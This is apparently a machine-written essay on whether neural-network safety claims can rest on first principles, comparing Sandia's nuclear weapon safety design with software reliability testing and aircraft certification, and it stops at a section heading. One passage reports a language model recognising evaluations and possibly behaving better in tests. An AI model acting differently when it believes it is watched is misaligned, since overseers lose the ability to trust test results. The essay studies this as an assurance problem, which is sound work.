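# Whether neural-network safety claims can be grounded in first principles rather than testing

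## What a first-principles safety claim is, and the nuclear weapon example

A safety claim is a statement that a specific harmful outcome will not happen, or will happen no more often than a stated rate. Engineers support most safety claims by testing. They run the system many times, count the failures and infer a rate. But nobody can run enough trials to show that an event happens less than once in a billion lifetimes, so engineers argue for such claims from well-established laws and a design they know in detail. A claim supported this way is a first-principles claim, and it covers a whole class of conditions, including untested ones. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, learn their behaviour from data, and developers mostly support safety claims about them by testing. Can any safety claim about a neural network be grounded in first principles, and if so, what range of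 conditions can it cover?

The clearest working example comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. Its staff have to justify a probability for an event that has never happened.

### The Walske criteria

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Defense Department official who chaired the committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission with two limits on accidental nuclear explosions. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes the letter. The limits, which engineers call the Walske criteria, apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, an early step in deliberate use:

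- in normal environments, at most 1 chance in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon lifetime;
- in abnormal environments, at most 1 chance in 10⁶ (one in a million) per accident or exposure.

A normal environment is one in which the military expects the weapon to keep working, such as storage or routine flight. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash, a fuel fire or a lightning strike, nobody expects the weapon to keep working, but it still must not explode. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) lists both limits among Sandia's requirements fifty years later.

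The letter also defined what the numbers meant. According to Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, it was unclear before 1968 whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime. Some agencies also multiplied by the small probability of an accident, which made any design look better. Walske's limits apply to a single weapon, and the accident limit assumes that the accident has already happened. "Nuclear detonation" means an energy release greater than that of 4 pounds of TNT. So an engineer who claims that a weapon meets the criteria knows what would make the claim false.

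### Why accident records and tests could not support the numbers

Sandia formed a safety department at about the same time, and its engineers soon concluded that the available evidence could not show that weapons met these limits. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 U.S. nuclear weapon accidents, and none produced even a partial nuclear explosion. But 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are weak evidence for a rate of one in a million. The accidents also differ from one another, and the next one may not resemble any of them. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat. Wolfgang points out that the designers had not anticipated this combination.

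Deliberate testing does little better. Brewer estimates that it would take roughly 700 failure-free tests to show with 50% confidence that one subsystem meets a far weaker limit, 1 in 1,000, under one subset of conditions. Donnell adds that tests to destruction are prohibitively expensive and that no facilities exist to reproduce the specified accidents. More fundamentally, Donnell argues, even unlimited tests would sample only the accidents that somebody had thought to stage.

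Tests were, however, very good at showing that engineers' physical intuitions were wrong. Early designers had assumed that a fire would open soldered joints and so break the firing circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. When the safety department burned real components, circuit boards melted and shorted to new places, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. Weaver describes a "burned board room" where the department showed the remains to managers and visiting officials. The old assumptions, though they sounded like physics, failed because they concerned parts that nobody had designed to behave in any particular way in a fire.

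Sandia responded by adding parts whose behaviour would be easy to predict in nearly all accidents, and it stopped asking how the existing parts would behave in each one. Sandia Laboratories' *Achieving Nuclear Weapon System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) already states the aim of shrinking the portion of the weapon on which safety depends and reducing the need to define the accident precisely.

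### One strong link and one weak link

Four principles organise the design: isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence. One switch and one meltable part are enough to explain the first three.

A modern nuclear weapon has its nuclear material and high explosive permanently assembled, and it needs electrical energy at the detonators to explode as intended. Designers enclose the critical components in a metal barrier to keep that energy out, which is called isolation. But the weapon has to work when the president orders it to, so the barrier needs a way to let the energy through. This is the strong link, a mechanical switch sturdy enough to keep blocking the energy through a great deal of abuse.

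Incompatibility means that a strong link opens only to a "unique signal", a pattern that the designers choose to be extremely unlike anything the weapon's surroundings produce. Older switches on many weapons responded instead to a 28-volt supply from the aircraft, which a loose wire in a crash could also deliver. Sensors that waited for the acceleration or air pressure of a real drop had a similar weakness, because a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft also drops. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, gives an example of a unique signal, a sequence of 24 events of two kinds, A and B, in irregular order. About 16.8 million such sequences are possible. A wrong pattern locks the strong link permanently in its safe position, so a stray source cannot make repeated attempts. The weapon does not store the pattern, so the crew has to supply it, as a sign that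 a human being intends the explosion.

Isolation is vulnerable to heat, because a long enough fuel fire will soften any barrier and any switch. Inoperability addresses this by disabling the weapon before isolation fails. A weak link is a component the weapon needs in order to detonate, and it contains a material that melts well below the temperature at which the barriers and strong links fail. Wolfgang calls this the thermal race and compares it to asking whether a steel combination lock or an ice cream bar will melt sooner in a fire.

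Engineers can calculate the chance of losing the race. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, start from two things for each link: how its temperature rises during the fire, and at what temperature it fails, with the uncertainty in both. From these they obtain S(t), the probability that the strong link has failed by time t, and W(t), the same for the weak link. For one link of each kind the probability that the strong link fails first is

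P = ∫ [1 − W(t)] dS(t),

which adds up, over every moment at which the strong link might fail, the chance that the weak link is still intact.

In their check on the method, every link has identical properties, so only the order of failure matters. With two strong links and one weak link, both strong links fail before the weak one in one case out of three. To reduce that to one in a million, the designers can rely only on differences between the links, in their materials and how quickly they heat up.

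The argument needs very little information about the fire. It holds whether jet fuel or rocket propellant is burning, and for however long, provided the weak link heats up along with the strong link. A flame that heated only the strong link could make it fail first, so the calculation gives each link its own temperature history.

### Multiplying three modest numbers

No single switch or weak link gets a design to one in a billion. Sandia's designers use three safety subsystems and claim only 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) for each. Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, writes out the product:

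10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

One of the three subsystems is designed for normal environments and the other two for accidents. For a crash, engineers count only the two accident subsystems, which gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, Walske's limit for accidents. For normal environments they count all three, which gives 10⁻⁹, his other limit.

The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, meaning that one failure makes the other no more likely. Otherwise, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. Suppose whatever defeats the first subsystem also defeats the second one time in ten. The probability that both fail is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the limit, even though each subsystem alone is as reliable as before.

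People usually get this wrong by relying on spare copies. *Safety Threats from Electronic Products* (Huffman, 2019) describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a number in the control software grew too large for the space reserved for it and the computer crashed. The rocket switched to its backup computer, which had already crashed because it was running the same software.

Sandia's designers therefore separate the subsystems physically and make them differ in materials, kind of energy, and sometimes design team. In Brewer's example, one interlock takes ten seconds to operate and another latches again unless it operates within 0.3 seconds. It is hard to think of one accidental disturbance that would satisfy both, and that is about as strong as the support for independence gets. Brewer concedes that the textbook definition of independence assumes plenty of data, and that engineers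 have to use judgment where data are scarce. The 2009 slides add that people tend to overestimate the independence of redundant safeguards. For instance, an inspector who trusts a colleague's work looks at it less carefully.

### What "first principles" contributes, and what it leaves to testing

Brewer's slides list "First Principles of Physics & Chemistry" among the things that a safety feature should rest on. Donnell defines these as inherent characteristics of a material, such as its melting temperature, electrical conductivity or tensile strength, that give a predictable response to a specified stimulus. Sandia's engineers therefore prefer passive features to active ones. A steel wall is passive because it protects without being triggered, whereas an air bag is active because it must be triggered in time. A safety argument that depends on fewer events can rest more on known material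 properties.

Weapon designers still rely on testing and simulation. Weaver describes computer models of mechanical, thermal and electrical behaviour at every level from component to whole weapon. Physical tests calibrate those models and cover complicated accidents that the models handle poorly. Factories verify materials and control changes to the parts that safety depends on, and engineers continue to take weapons from the stockpile to check how they are ageing. A separate Sandia department, with its own funding and managers, is responsible for challenging the designers' argument.

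This evidence shows that the weak link in the actual weapon contains the right material in the right place, and that the design includes nothing unintended. It does not measure a rate of one in a billion. Brewer writes that the numerical requirements "can NOT be proved" by a test program, and that Sandia instead *asserts* that it meets them through "robust engineering design based on 1st principles, limited testing, quality control, and expert judgment".

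Only one of the four items on that list is physics. The chemistry of two materials determines which melts at the lower temperature, but no law of nature sets a safety subsystem's failure rate at one in a thousand accidents or ensures that two subsystems share no hidden cause of failure. The one-in-a-billion figure in a Walske claim is therefore less certain than it looks, but the order of failure it relies on, with the weak link failing before the barrier, is about as firm as engineering gets.

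With that qualification, the example yields a yardstick. A first-principles safety claim needs:

1. a stated property, precise enough that everyone would agree on what violates it;
2. a law that predicts behaviour across a whole class of conditions, tried and untried;
3. a reason to believe that the built object obeys that law.

For the weak link, the property is "no nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT", the law is that the material melts at a known temperature, and the class is every fire that heats the links in the expected order. The evidence that the weapon conforms comes from design records that explain why the part is there and factory checks that the part matches those records. With the burned circuit boards, engineers had a property in mind and real hardware, but no reliable law for predicting what a charred board would do. Conformity can also be incomplete. *The Safety and Security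 of Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia brief from 2008, acknowledges that limits on mass and volume forced trade-offs that "precluded perfect implementation" of the principles.

### From weapons to software, and to neural networks

The method does not transfer easily. In *Deriving and applying generally applicable safety principles*, Cooper reports on a search for principles that might serve other applications. The search found useful strategies, mostly subsets and combinations of isolation, inoperability and incompatibility, but no further first principles based on physical law.

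A program has no melting point, so the nearest basis for a first-principles safety claim about software is logic. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, argues that as weapons go digital, software testing cannot meet the Walske criteria, because even a small program has far too many possible states to try. She proposes writing the code from the start in a form that can be analysed mathematically, so that engineers can prove it never enters a forbidden state. This argument has the same structure as the weapon argument, but relies on a theorem instead of a melting temperature. It also requires a person to write the program with the proof in mind, and nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line.

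A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of road sign. The numbers pass through layers of simple units in between. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With that function, a unit with weights 3 and −1 that receives 2 and 5 computes 3×2 − 1×5 = 1 and passes on 1. If it receives 2 and 7, it computes −1 and passes on 0. Nearly all of a network's computation consists of repeating this step, and the largest networks have many billions of weights. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text.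 The surrounding program picks a fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The weights start out random. During training, a program gives the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures the error. It then calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each weight a little to reduce the loss.

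The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs w×x. If w is 1, the input x is 3 and the desired output is 6, the network outputs 3 and the squared error is 9. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2×(3 − 6)×3 = −18, so increasing w reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the program changes w from 1 to 1.18, which raises the output to 3.54 and reduces the error to about 6.05. Training a large network repeats steps like this many times, adjusting all the weights together, over a huge collection of examples. Chatbot developers then add rounds in which people or other programs score whole answers, and similar steps adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

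People choose the arrangement of the layers, the training examples, the loss and the step size, but training sets the weights. People usually cannot say what any particular weight is for.

A safety claim about a network can have the same form as Walske's. For a network that reads road signs, the claim might be that no change of brightness below a stated amount will make it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. For a chatbot, it might be that the chatbot will give a user working instructions for a nerve agent in no more than one conversation in a billion.

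Held against the yardstick, these claims have their difficulties in different places from the weapon's. An engineer can write the road-sign property down exactly, at least for a given set of photographs. The chatbot property has no equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT, and two chemists might disagree about whether an answer crosses the line. The match between the built object and its description, which takes so much factory work for a weapon, is comparatively easy here: the network is its weights plus some arithmetic, and a computer can copy them without error. (Exact copies bring back the Ariane problem, though. Two copies of one network will make the same mistake on the same input, so their failure rates do not multiply.)

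The hard part for neural networks is finding a law that predicts their behaviour. In one sense developers know more about a network than Sandia's engineers can know about a bomb in a burning aircraft, since they can read every weight and repeat every step of the calculation. But each calculation gives the answer for only one input. A melting temperature summarises how a piece of metal will respond to any fire, while a list of several billion weights doesn't come with a similar summary of how the network will respond to any input. Without one, developers run the network on many inputs and count the failures, a method Sandia's engineers had found too weak to show that a bomb met Walske's numbers.

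## What testing can and cannot establish

The weakness of that method depends on the failure rate developers want to claim. Counting works well for a claim of one failure in a thousand uses, but is infeasible for most systems when the claim is one in a billion.

### Counting trials

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and one use has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through a single trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen n trials and no failures wants to rule out every value of p that would have made such a clean run unlikely. The usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%, which engineers report as 95% confidence. So n has to be large enough that

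(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small p this works out at n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A claim of one failure in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of one in a billion needs about three billion. (With 50% confidence the formula becomes n ≈ 0.7/p, which matches Brewer's estimate of 700 tests for one weapon subsystem.)

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means a system worse than the claimed limit would pass the same tests without a failure at most 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the claim is true. To calculate that probability, an engineer also has to state how plausible different failure rates were before the tests began.

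Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did the calculation for an observer with no prior opinion. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the formula gives one half. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this as a rule of thumb: n clean hours support about even odds of n more. Catastrophic failures in airliners must be rarer than about one in 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years. Accumulating that many hours would take a thousand copies running side by side more than a century. Even odds is also a low standard; by the same formula, a 95% chance of surviving the next t hours requires 19t hours of testing.

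Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered whether developers could extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as they repair bugs, instead of waiting. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet an airliner's requirement after 23 repairs, but the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear, because frequent bugs turn up early and the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

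Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A system that receives one input a day, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, needs only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. A network that reads road signs receives inputs far more often than once a day, but it is quick to run and easy to copy. At 1,000 photographs a second, a computer would get through three billion in 35 days. The number of trials may therefore not be the obstacle for a network, provided somebody can find three billion suitable photographs and knows the right answer for each.

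### What examining the design adds

Regulators certify airliners without 115,000 years of test flights, partly by examining how the manufacturer built the software. The industry's standard for this, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical class of software, covering such things as the requirements, the code and the links between them. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that this work makes sense as support for the belief that the software has no dangerous faults at all. A program without faults will not fail however long it runs, so confidence in fault-freeness applies to any period of use, whereas a fixed number of tests gives weaker evidence as the period gets longer.

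Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine that belief with test results. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give a version that takes five steps:

1. Before testing, state a probability P that the software is fault-free. This is the prior confidence, and it comes from examining the design.
2. If the software is not fault-free, suppose that it fails with some unknown probability q on each use.
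3. Run n trials and see no failures. A faulty program would manage this with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the clean run counts against the faulty case.
4. Calculate the probability of surviving m further uses, which is [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].
5. Since nobody knows q, use whichever value makes the answer worst.

The worst failure probability q is an intermediate one. A program that fails often would have failed during the tests, and one that almost never fails does little harm afterwards. The most dangerous program has a fault rare enough to go unseen in n trials but common enough to appear in the next m. An engineer who assumes this worst case doesn't have to guess q.

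Working through the formula gives these minimum probabilities of no failure after n clean trials:

| Prior confidence that the software is fault-free | Next n uses | Next 10n uses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| No prior opinion (Littlewood and Strigini) | 50% | 9% |

(The last row is a single estimate under one model of ignorance, not a guaranteed minimum.)

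The top row is the basis for the tenfold gain that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which someone who is 95% confident in the design can expect n hours without failure to be followed by another 10n. Most of the 96% comes from that prior confidence, which guarantees a 95% chance of never failing even without tests. The n trials reduce the worst-case chance of a failure over the next 10n uses from 5% to about 3.6%. Testing helps more over the next n uses, where it reduces that chance from 5% to 1.3%. The tenfold gain does not hold if the design review was wrong.

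An engineer can also choose a confidence level and calculate how many future hours the test record supports. After n hours of clean testing, the formula allows 95% confidence in failure-free running for about 3.1n more hours with a prior of 90%, 0.2n hours with a prior of 50%, and just under 0.05n hours with a prior of 10%. Covering the next 1,000 hours therefore takes roughly 320, 5,000 or 21,000 hours of clean testing, so an engineer needs far more testing when the design gives little reason for confidence.

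Even if testing can justify confidence in ten times as much operation, flight tests cannot cover the lifetime of a fleet. Rushby and colleagues put flight tests at perhaps 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. They argue that the regulator doesn't need confidence in the whole lifetime at once. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the few aircraft flying in the first year might accumulate 10⁵ hours, which requires only 10⁴ hours of prior testing. If that year passes without a failure, it provides the evidence for flying a larger fleet the next year. Engineers call this bootstrapping, and *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) formalises it for self-driving cars. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that it exposes early passengers to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but say the risk is tolerable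 at each stage if the process starts from justified confidence in the design, not from a clean record alone.

That confidence is hard to justify even for ordinary software. One possible basis for it is a development method's past successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row, all on products similar enough to the new one to be relevant evidence.

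The position is worse for a neural network. Nobody can say what most of the weights are for, so reading them gives little reason to believe that the network is fault-free. Often there is good reason to believe that it has faults. If a network has been seen to misread a sign, then P, the probability that it is fault-free, is zero, and the formula gives no guarantee about the future.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem for self-driving cars by replacing "fault-free" with an engineering goal, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and asking how confident the developers are that the car meets it. They compare their results with a RAND Corporation study that used the simple 3/p calculation. In that study, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver took 275 million miles without a death, which Strigini (2021) equates to 100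 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if the developers start out 90% confident that the car meets the goal, and 476 million if they start out 10% confident, which is more than if they had claimed no prior knowledge.

The gap makes sense in terms of odds. Confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the 95% target is odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to roughly double the odds. With a starting confidence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, they have to multiply the odds by 171.

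But the 90% needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from conventional safety systems that back up the learned ones and are simple enough to verify, an arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby also favour. The engineer then benefits from examining the design of the backup systems rather than that of the network. This method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles the cars drive.

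### What the count takes for granted

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real use, that someone can tell a failure from a success, that the trials are independent, and that the system and its surroundings stay the same after testing. Any of these assumptions can fail for ordinary software, and each is harder to satisfy for neural networks.

To represent real use, the tests have to be a random sample from the operating distribution, which is the mix of inputs the system will meet in use, each as often as it will meet it. Suppose a network misreads one snow-covered stop sign in ten and makes no other mistakes. If snow-covered signs make up one in 10,000 of the test photographs, the network fails once in 100,000 tests. In a place where one sign in ten has snow on it, the same network fails once in a hundred. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*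 (2025) gives the medical example of an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. Training makes this problem worse because it reduces the average error partly by allowing more mistakes on rare cases. The report also describes many uses as "open worlds", in which new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing, and a sample taken today cannot include them.

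Testing is also limited because some of a chatbot's users are looking for failures. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent will try one wording after another and may publish the wording that works. A prompt that never appeared in testing can then become common overnight, so the failure rate measured on earlier conversations is a poor guide to the rate afterward.

Another problem is judging the results. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, observes that fast, cheap computers had made very large numbers of simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct had become more important. The same is true of neural networks today. Nobody can read three billion chatbot answers, so another program has to judge them. If that program misses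 half of all failures at random, developers can compensate by doubling the number of trials, but more trials won't help if it always misses one type of failure, such as a dangerous recipe disguised as fiction.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between test results leads to dangerously optimistic claims. A thousand prompts made from one template, for example, may be closer to one trial than to a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, for a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence, a growing run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in the system, because a very long run without failures is consistent with both a low failure rate and tests that merely repeat one another.

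Developers retrain networks often, and retraining changes the weights, so strictly speaking the count begins again with each new version. How much of the old record carries over depends on how confident the developers are that the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues work this out for a car whose old version had driven 69 million clean miles. The new version needs no further miles if the developers are certain that it is at least as safe, about 19 million if they are 99% confident, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident, which is well over twice what the old version needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes more recent attempts to carry evidence across versions, which also rely on assumptions about improvement or on prior confidence that the software is fault-free.

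Unlike a bomb or an autopilot, a language model can pick up signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card (a safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, describes increased signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the trials measure only its behaviour in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it takes a conversation to be real, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Then only about 300 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real conversations, and they support a claimed failure rate of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If it recognises every test, running more trials provides no further evidence about that behaviour.

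This can happen without deliberate deception if training rewarded good behaviour mostly in conversations that look like tests. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. But to rely on the results, they would have to show that the model cannot distinguish the tests from real use, which is another claim about the network's behaviour.

Current models still fail on some easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of this drop is due to compounding, since a model that is right 97% of the time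 gets four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. The researchers chose the questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

These results show that the models are not fault-free and that a model can be unreliable despite a high headline score. Even a perfect score would not have proved much. By the 3/p rule, 544 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most about one in 180, and only for questions of the same kind.

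### The case for relying on testing

An empiricist could reply that the comparison with physics is unfair because "first principles" are just old test results that people no longer dispute. Every physical law is accepted because it has survived tests. Sandia's engineers know the temperature at which a weak link melts because somebody melted samples and measured it, and they were wrong about circuit boards in a fire when they reasoned about them without burning any.

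Experience in service also provides substantial evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini are not optimists, but they accept that very reliable products containing complex software exist, and that statistics from many copies in use demonstrate it. Their example is the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A popular chatbot builds up a record quickly, since it will reach 62 million conversations much sooner than an airliner family reaches 62 million flights.

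Many claims are modest. Three thousand well-chosen trials are enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, and Zhao and colleagues find that strong prior confidence reduces the number of trials needed to below 1,000. Thirty thousand trials would support one in 10,000. British nuclear guidelines from 1991 allowed no claim better than that for safety-critical software and relied on separate safety mechanisms for the rest. Sandia claimed only one in 1,000 for each subsystem. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect.

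If a network has a narrow task, a stable operating distribution and an easy, reliable check on its answers, testing can support a claimed failure rate near one in 1,000, and often a lower one, without a theory of the weights.

The comparison with physical law is less convincing, because a test of a metal supports broader conclusions than a test of a network. Measurements on a few samples apply to every other piece of the same alloy, since the theory of metals identifies which differences matter, such as composition and pressure, and predicts that small changes in them will usually have small effects. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress becomes too great, so a program that handles a hard input may still fail on an easy one, whereas a bridge that holds 50 tonnes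 will also hold 30.

A neural network's arithmetic is smoother than that of most programs, but according to the National Academies report, its safety still depends on assuming that it behaves sensibly between the examples in its data. That assumption can fail, as when researchers fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects. So 3,000 trials of a network give a failure rate for the mix of inputs tested, rather than helping to confirm a law as 3,000 measurements of an alloy can.

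The record of airliners doesn't support relying on testing alone either. Regulators examined each design before the aircraft entered service, and the bootstrapping argument needs that examination as its starting point. The assessment can still be badly wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Aviation copes partly because investigators study each failure and regulators can ground the fleet while engineers correct the fault, which works when society can bear the first failure.

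Modest failure rates also produce many failures at scale. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, and holds a million a day, gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Adding a second copy of the same network does not let developers multiply failure rates together, as Sandia did, to get a lower one. When the harm is severe enough, developers also cannot rely on a service record instead. If the claim that a chatbot will not hand out a working nerve-agent recipe is wrong, developers will learn this from its service record only after somebody has the recipe.

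## The objection that trained weights have no design intent

Regulators can start from confidence in an airliner's software because they have examined its design, and engineers have a fairly settled idea of what such an examination should show. They begin with requirements, which describe what the system should bring about in the world, and write a specification of how the system will behave to achieve that. Bloomfield and Rushby then list three things to verify:

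- intent: the specification captures the requirements correctly and completely;
- correctness: the implementation does what the specification describes;
- innocuity: any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity matters because real programs contain code they don't need. A programmer who needs two trigonometric functions installs a library of fifty, and somebody has to show that the other 48 are harmless.

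These are the Overarching Properties. According to Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software, such as neural networks, that existing standards cannot handle. The objection is that a neural network cannot have all three, or at least that nobody can show that it does:

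1. Nobody can run enough tests to support a claim of very rare failure, so such a claim needs some other reason to believe that the component has no dangerous faults.
2. Engineers get that reason by showing intent, correctness and innocuity.
3. To show these, they trace each requirement down to the parts that fulfil it, and each part back up to a requirement.
4. Training sets a network's weights, and nobody had a purpose in mind for any of them.
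5. So nobody can trace a requirement down to the weights, or a weight back up to a requirement.
6. So a safety claim about a network is only as strong as its tests.

### From a requirement to a line of code, or to a weight

In a report for the FAA, Paul and colleagues work through a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. One requirement is that the system compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's.

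Suppose first that an ordinary program does this from two compass headings. The specification is to subtract the aircraft's heading from the runway's and express the result as an angle between −180° and 180°. One line of code does the subtraction, and another subtracts 360 from any result above 180. If the runway points to 355° and the aircraft to 5°, the first line gives 350° and the second corrects it to −10°. A reviewer can say what each line is for and what would happen without it. Without the second line, for example, an aircraft 10° off would appear to need almost a full turn. If a third line copies the result to a log, no requirement explains it, so the innocuity task is to show that a full log cannot delay the calculation.

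The neural network version takes an image as input and outputs an angle. The top of the chain looks much the same, since the system's requirement becomes a requirement that the network compute the angle whenever it receives a suitable image. One level down, Paul and colleagues replace the programmer's subtraction with a requirement that the training data exercise all known non-adversarial variations in the input that can affect the output.

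The only things below that are the weights. Suppose training has set one of them to −0.37. If an engineer changes it to zero, the angle may shift by a fraction of a degree on some images and not change on others. The engineer could measure the change but could not name the requirement the weight served.

Searching for unexplained parts also fails in a neural network. Programmers measure coverage by recording which lines of code their tests run, and a line that no test reaches may be one that no requirement called for. In a network, every unit takes part in every calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage, which makes the measure useless.

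### Two different gaps

People who build and certify aircraft raise this objection. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, write that behavioural intent "emerges implicitly from training rather than from 'shall' statements". *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts source code that engineers can trace to functional requirements with a machine-developed low-level design that they cannot trace directly. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) similarly complains that the techniques in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, do not handle software whose internal structure nobody can analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that for learned components there are "no strong reasons to justify intent or correctness verification other than statistical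 observation".

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, find a gap at an earlier stage, the specification. Building on work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they argue that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, presupposes a complete specification for each component. A training set cannot serve as one because it leaves out nearly all the inputs the component could receive. For some tasks, nobody could write a complete specification at all. People recognise pedestrians easily, but they do it partly by comparison with examples, and no list of necessary and sufficient conditions seems to capture the category.

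This second gap would exist even without training, because a programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would have no complete specification either. By contrast, geometry specifies the runway angle exactly, and only the link from that specification to the weights is missing. So "nobody designed the weights" can cover two complaints that need different solutions. One is that nobody specified what the network should do, and the other is that nobody can trace the specification into the network.

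Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software techniques in the standard and sorted the 34 that apply to individual components by whether they still work for a learned one. Some do, such as deliberately breaking connections to see what happens. A line-by-line walk-through needs adapting, and a ban on reusing variable names has no meaning for a network. A longer report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software part of the standard requirement by requirement, but described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as in its infancy.

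### Putting the intent into the data

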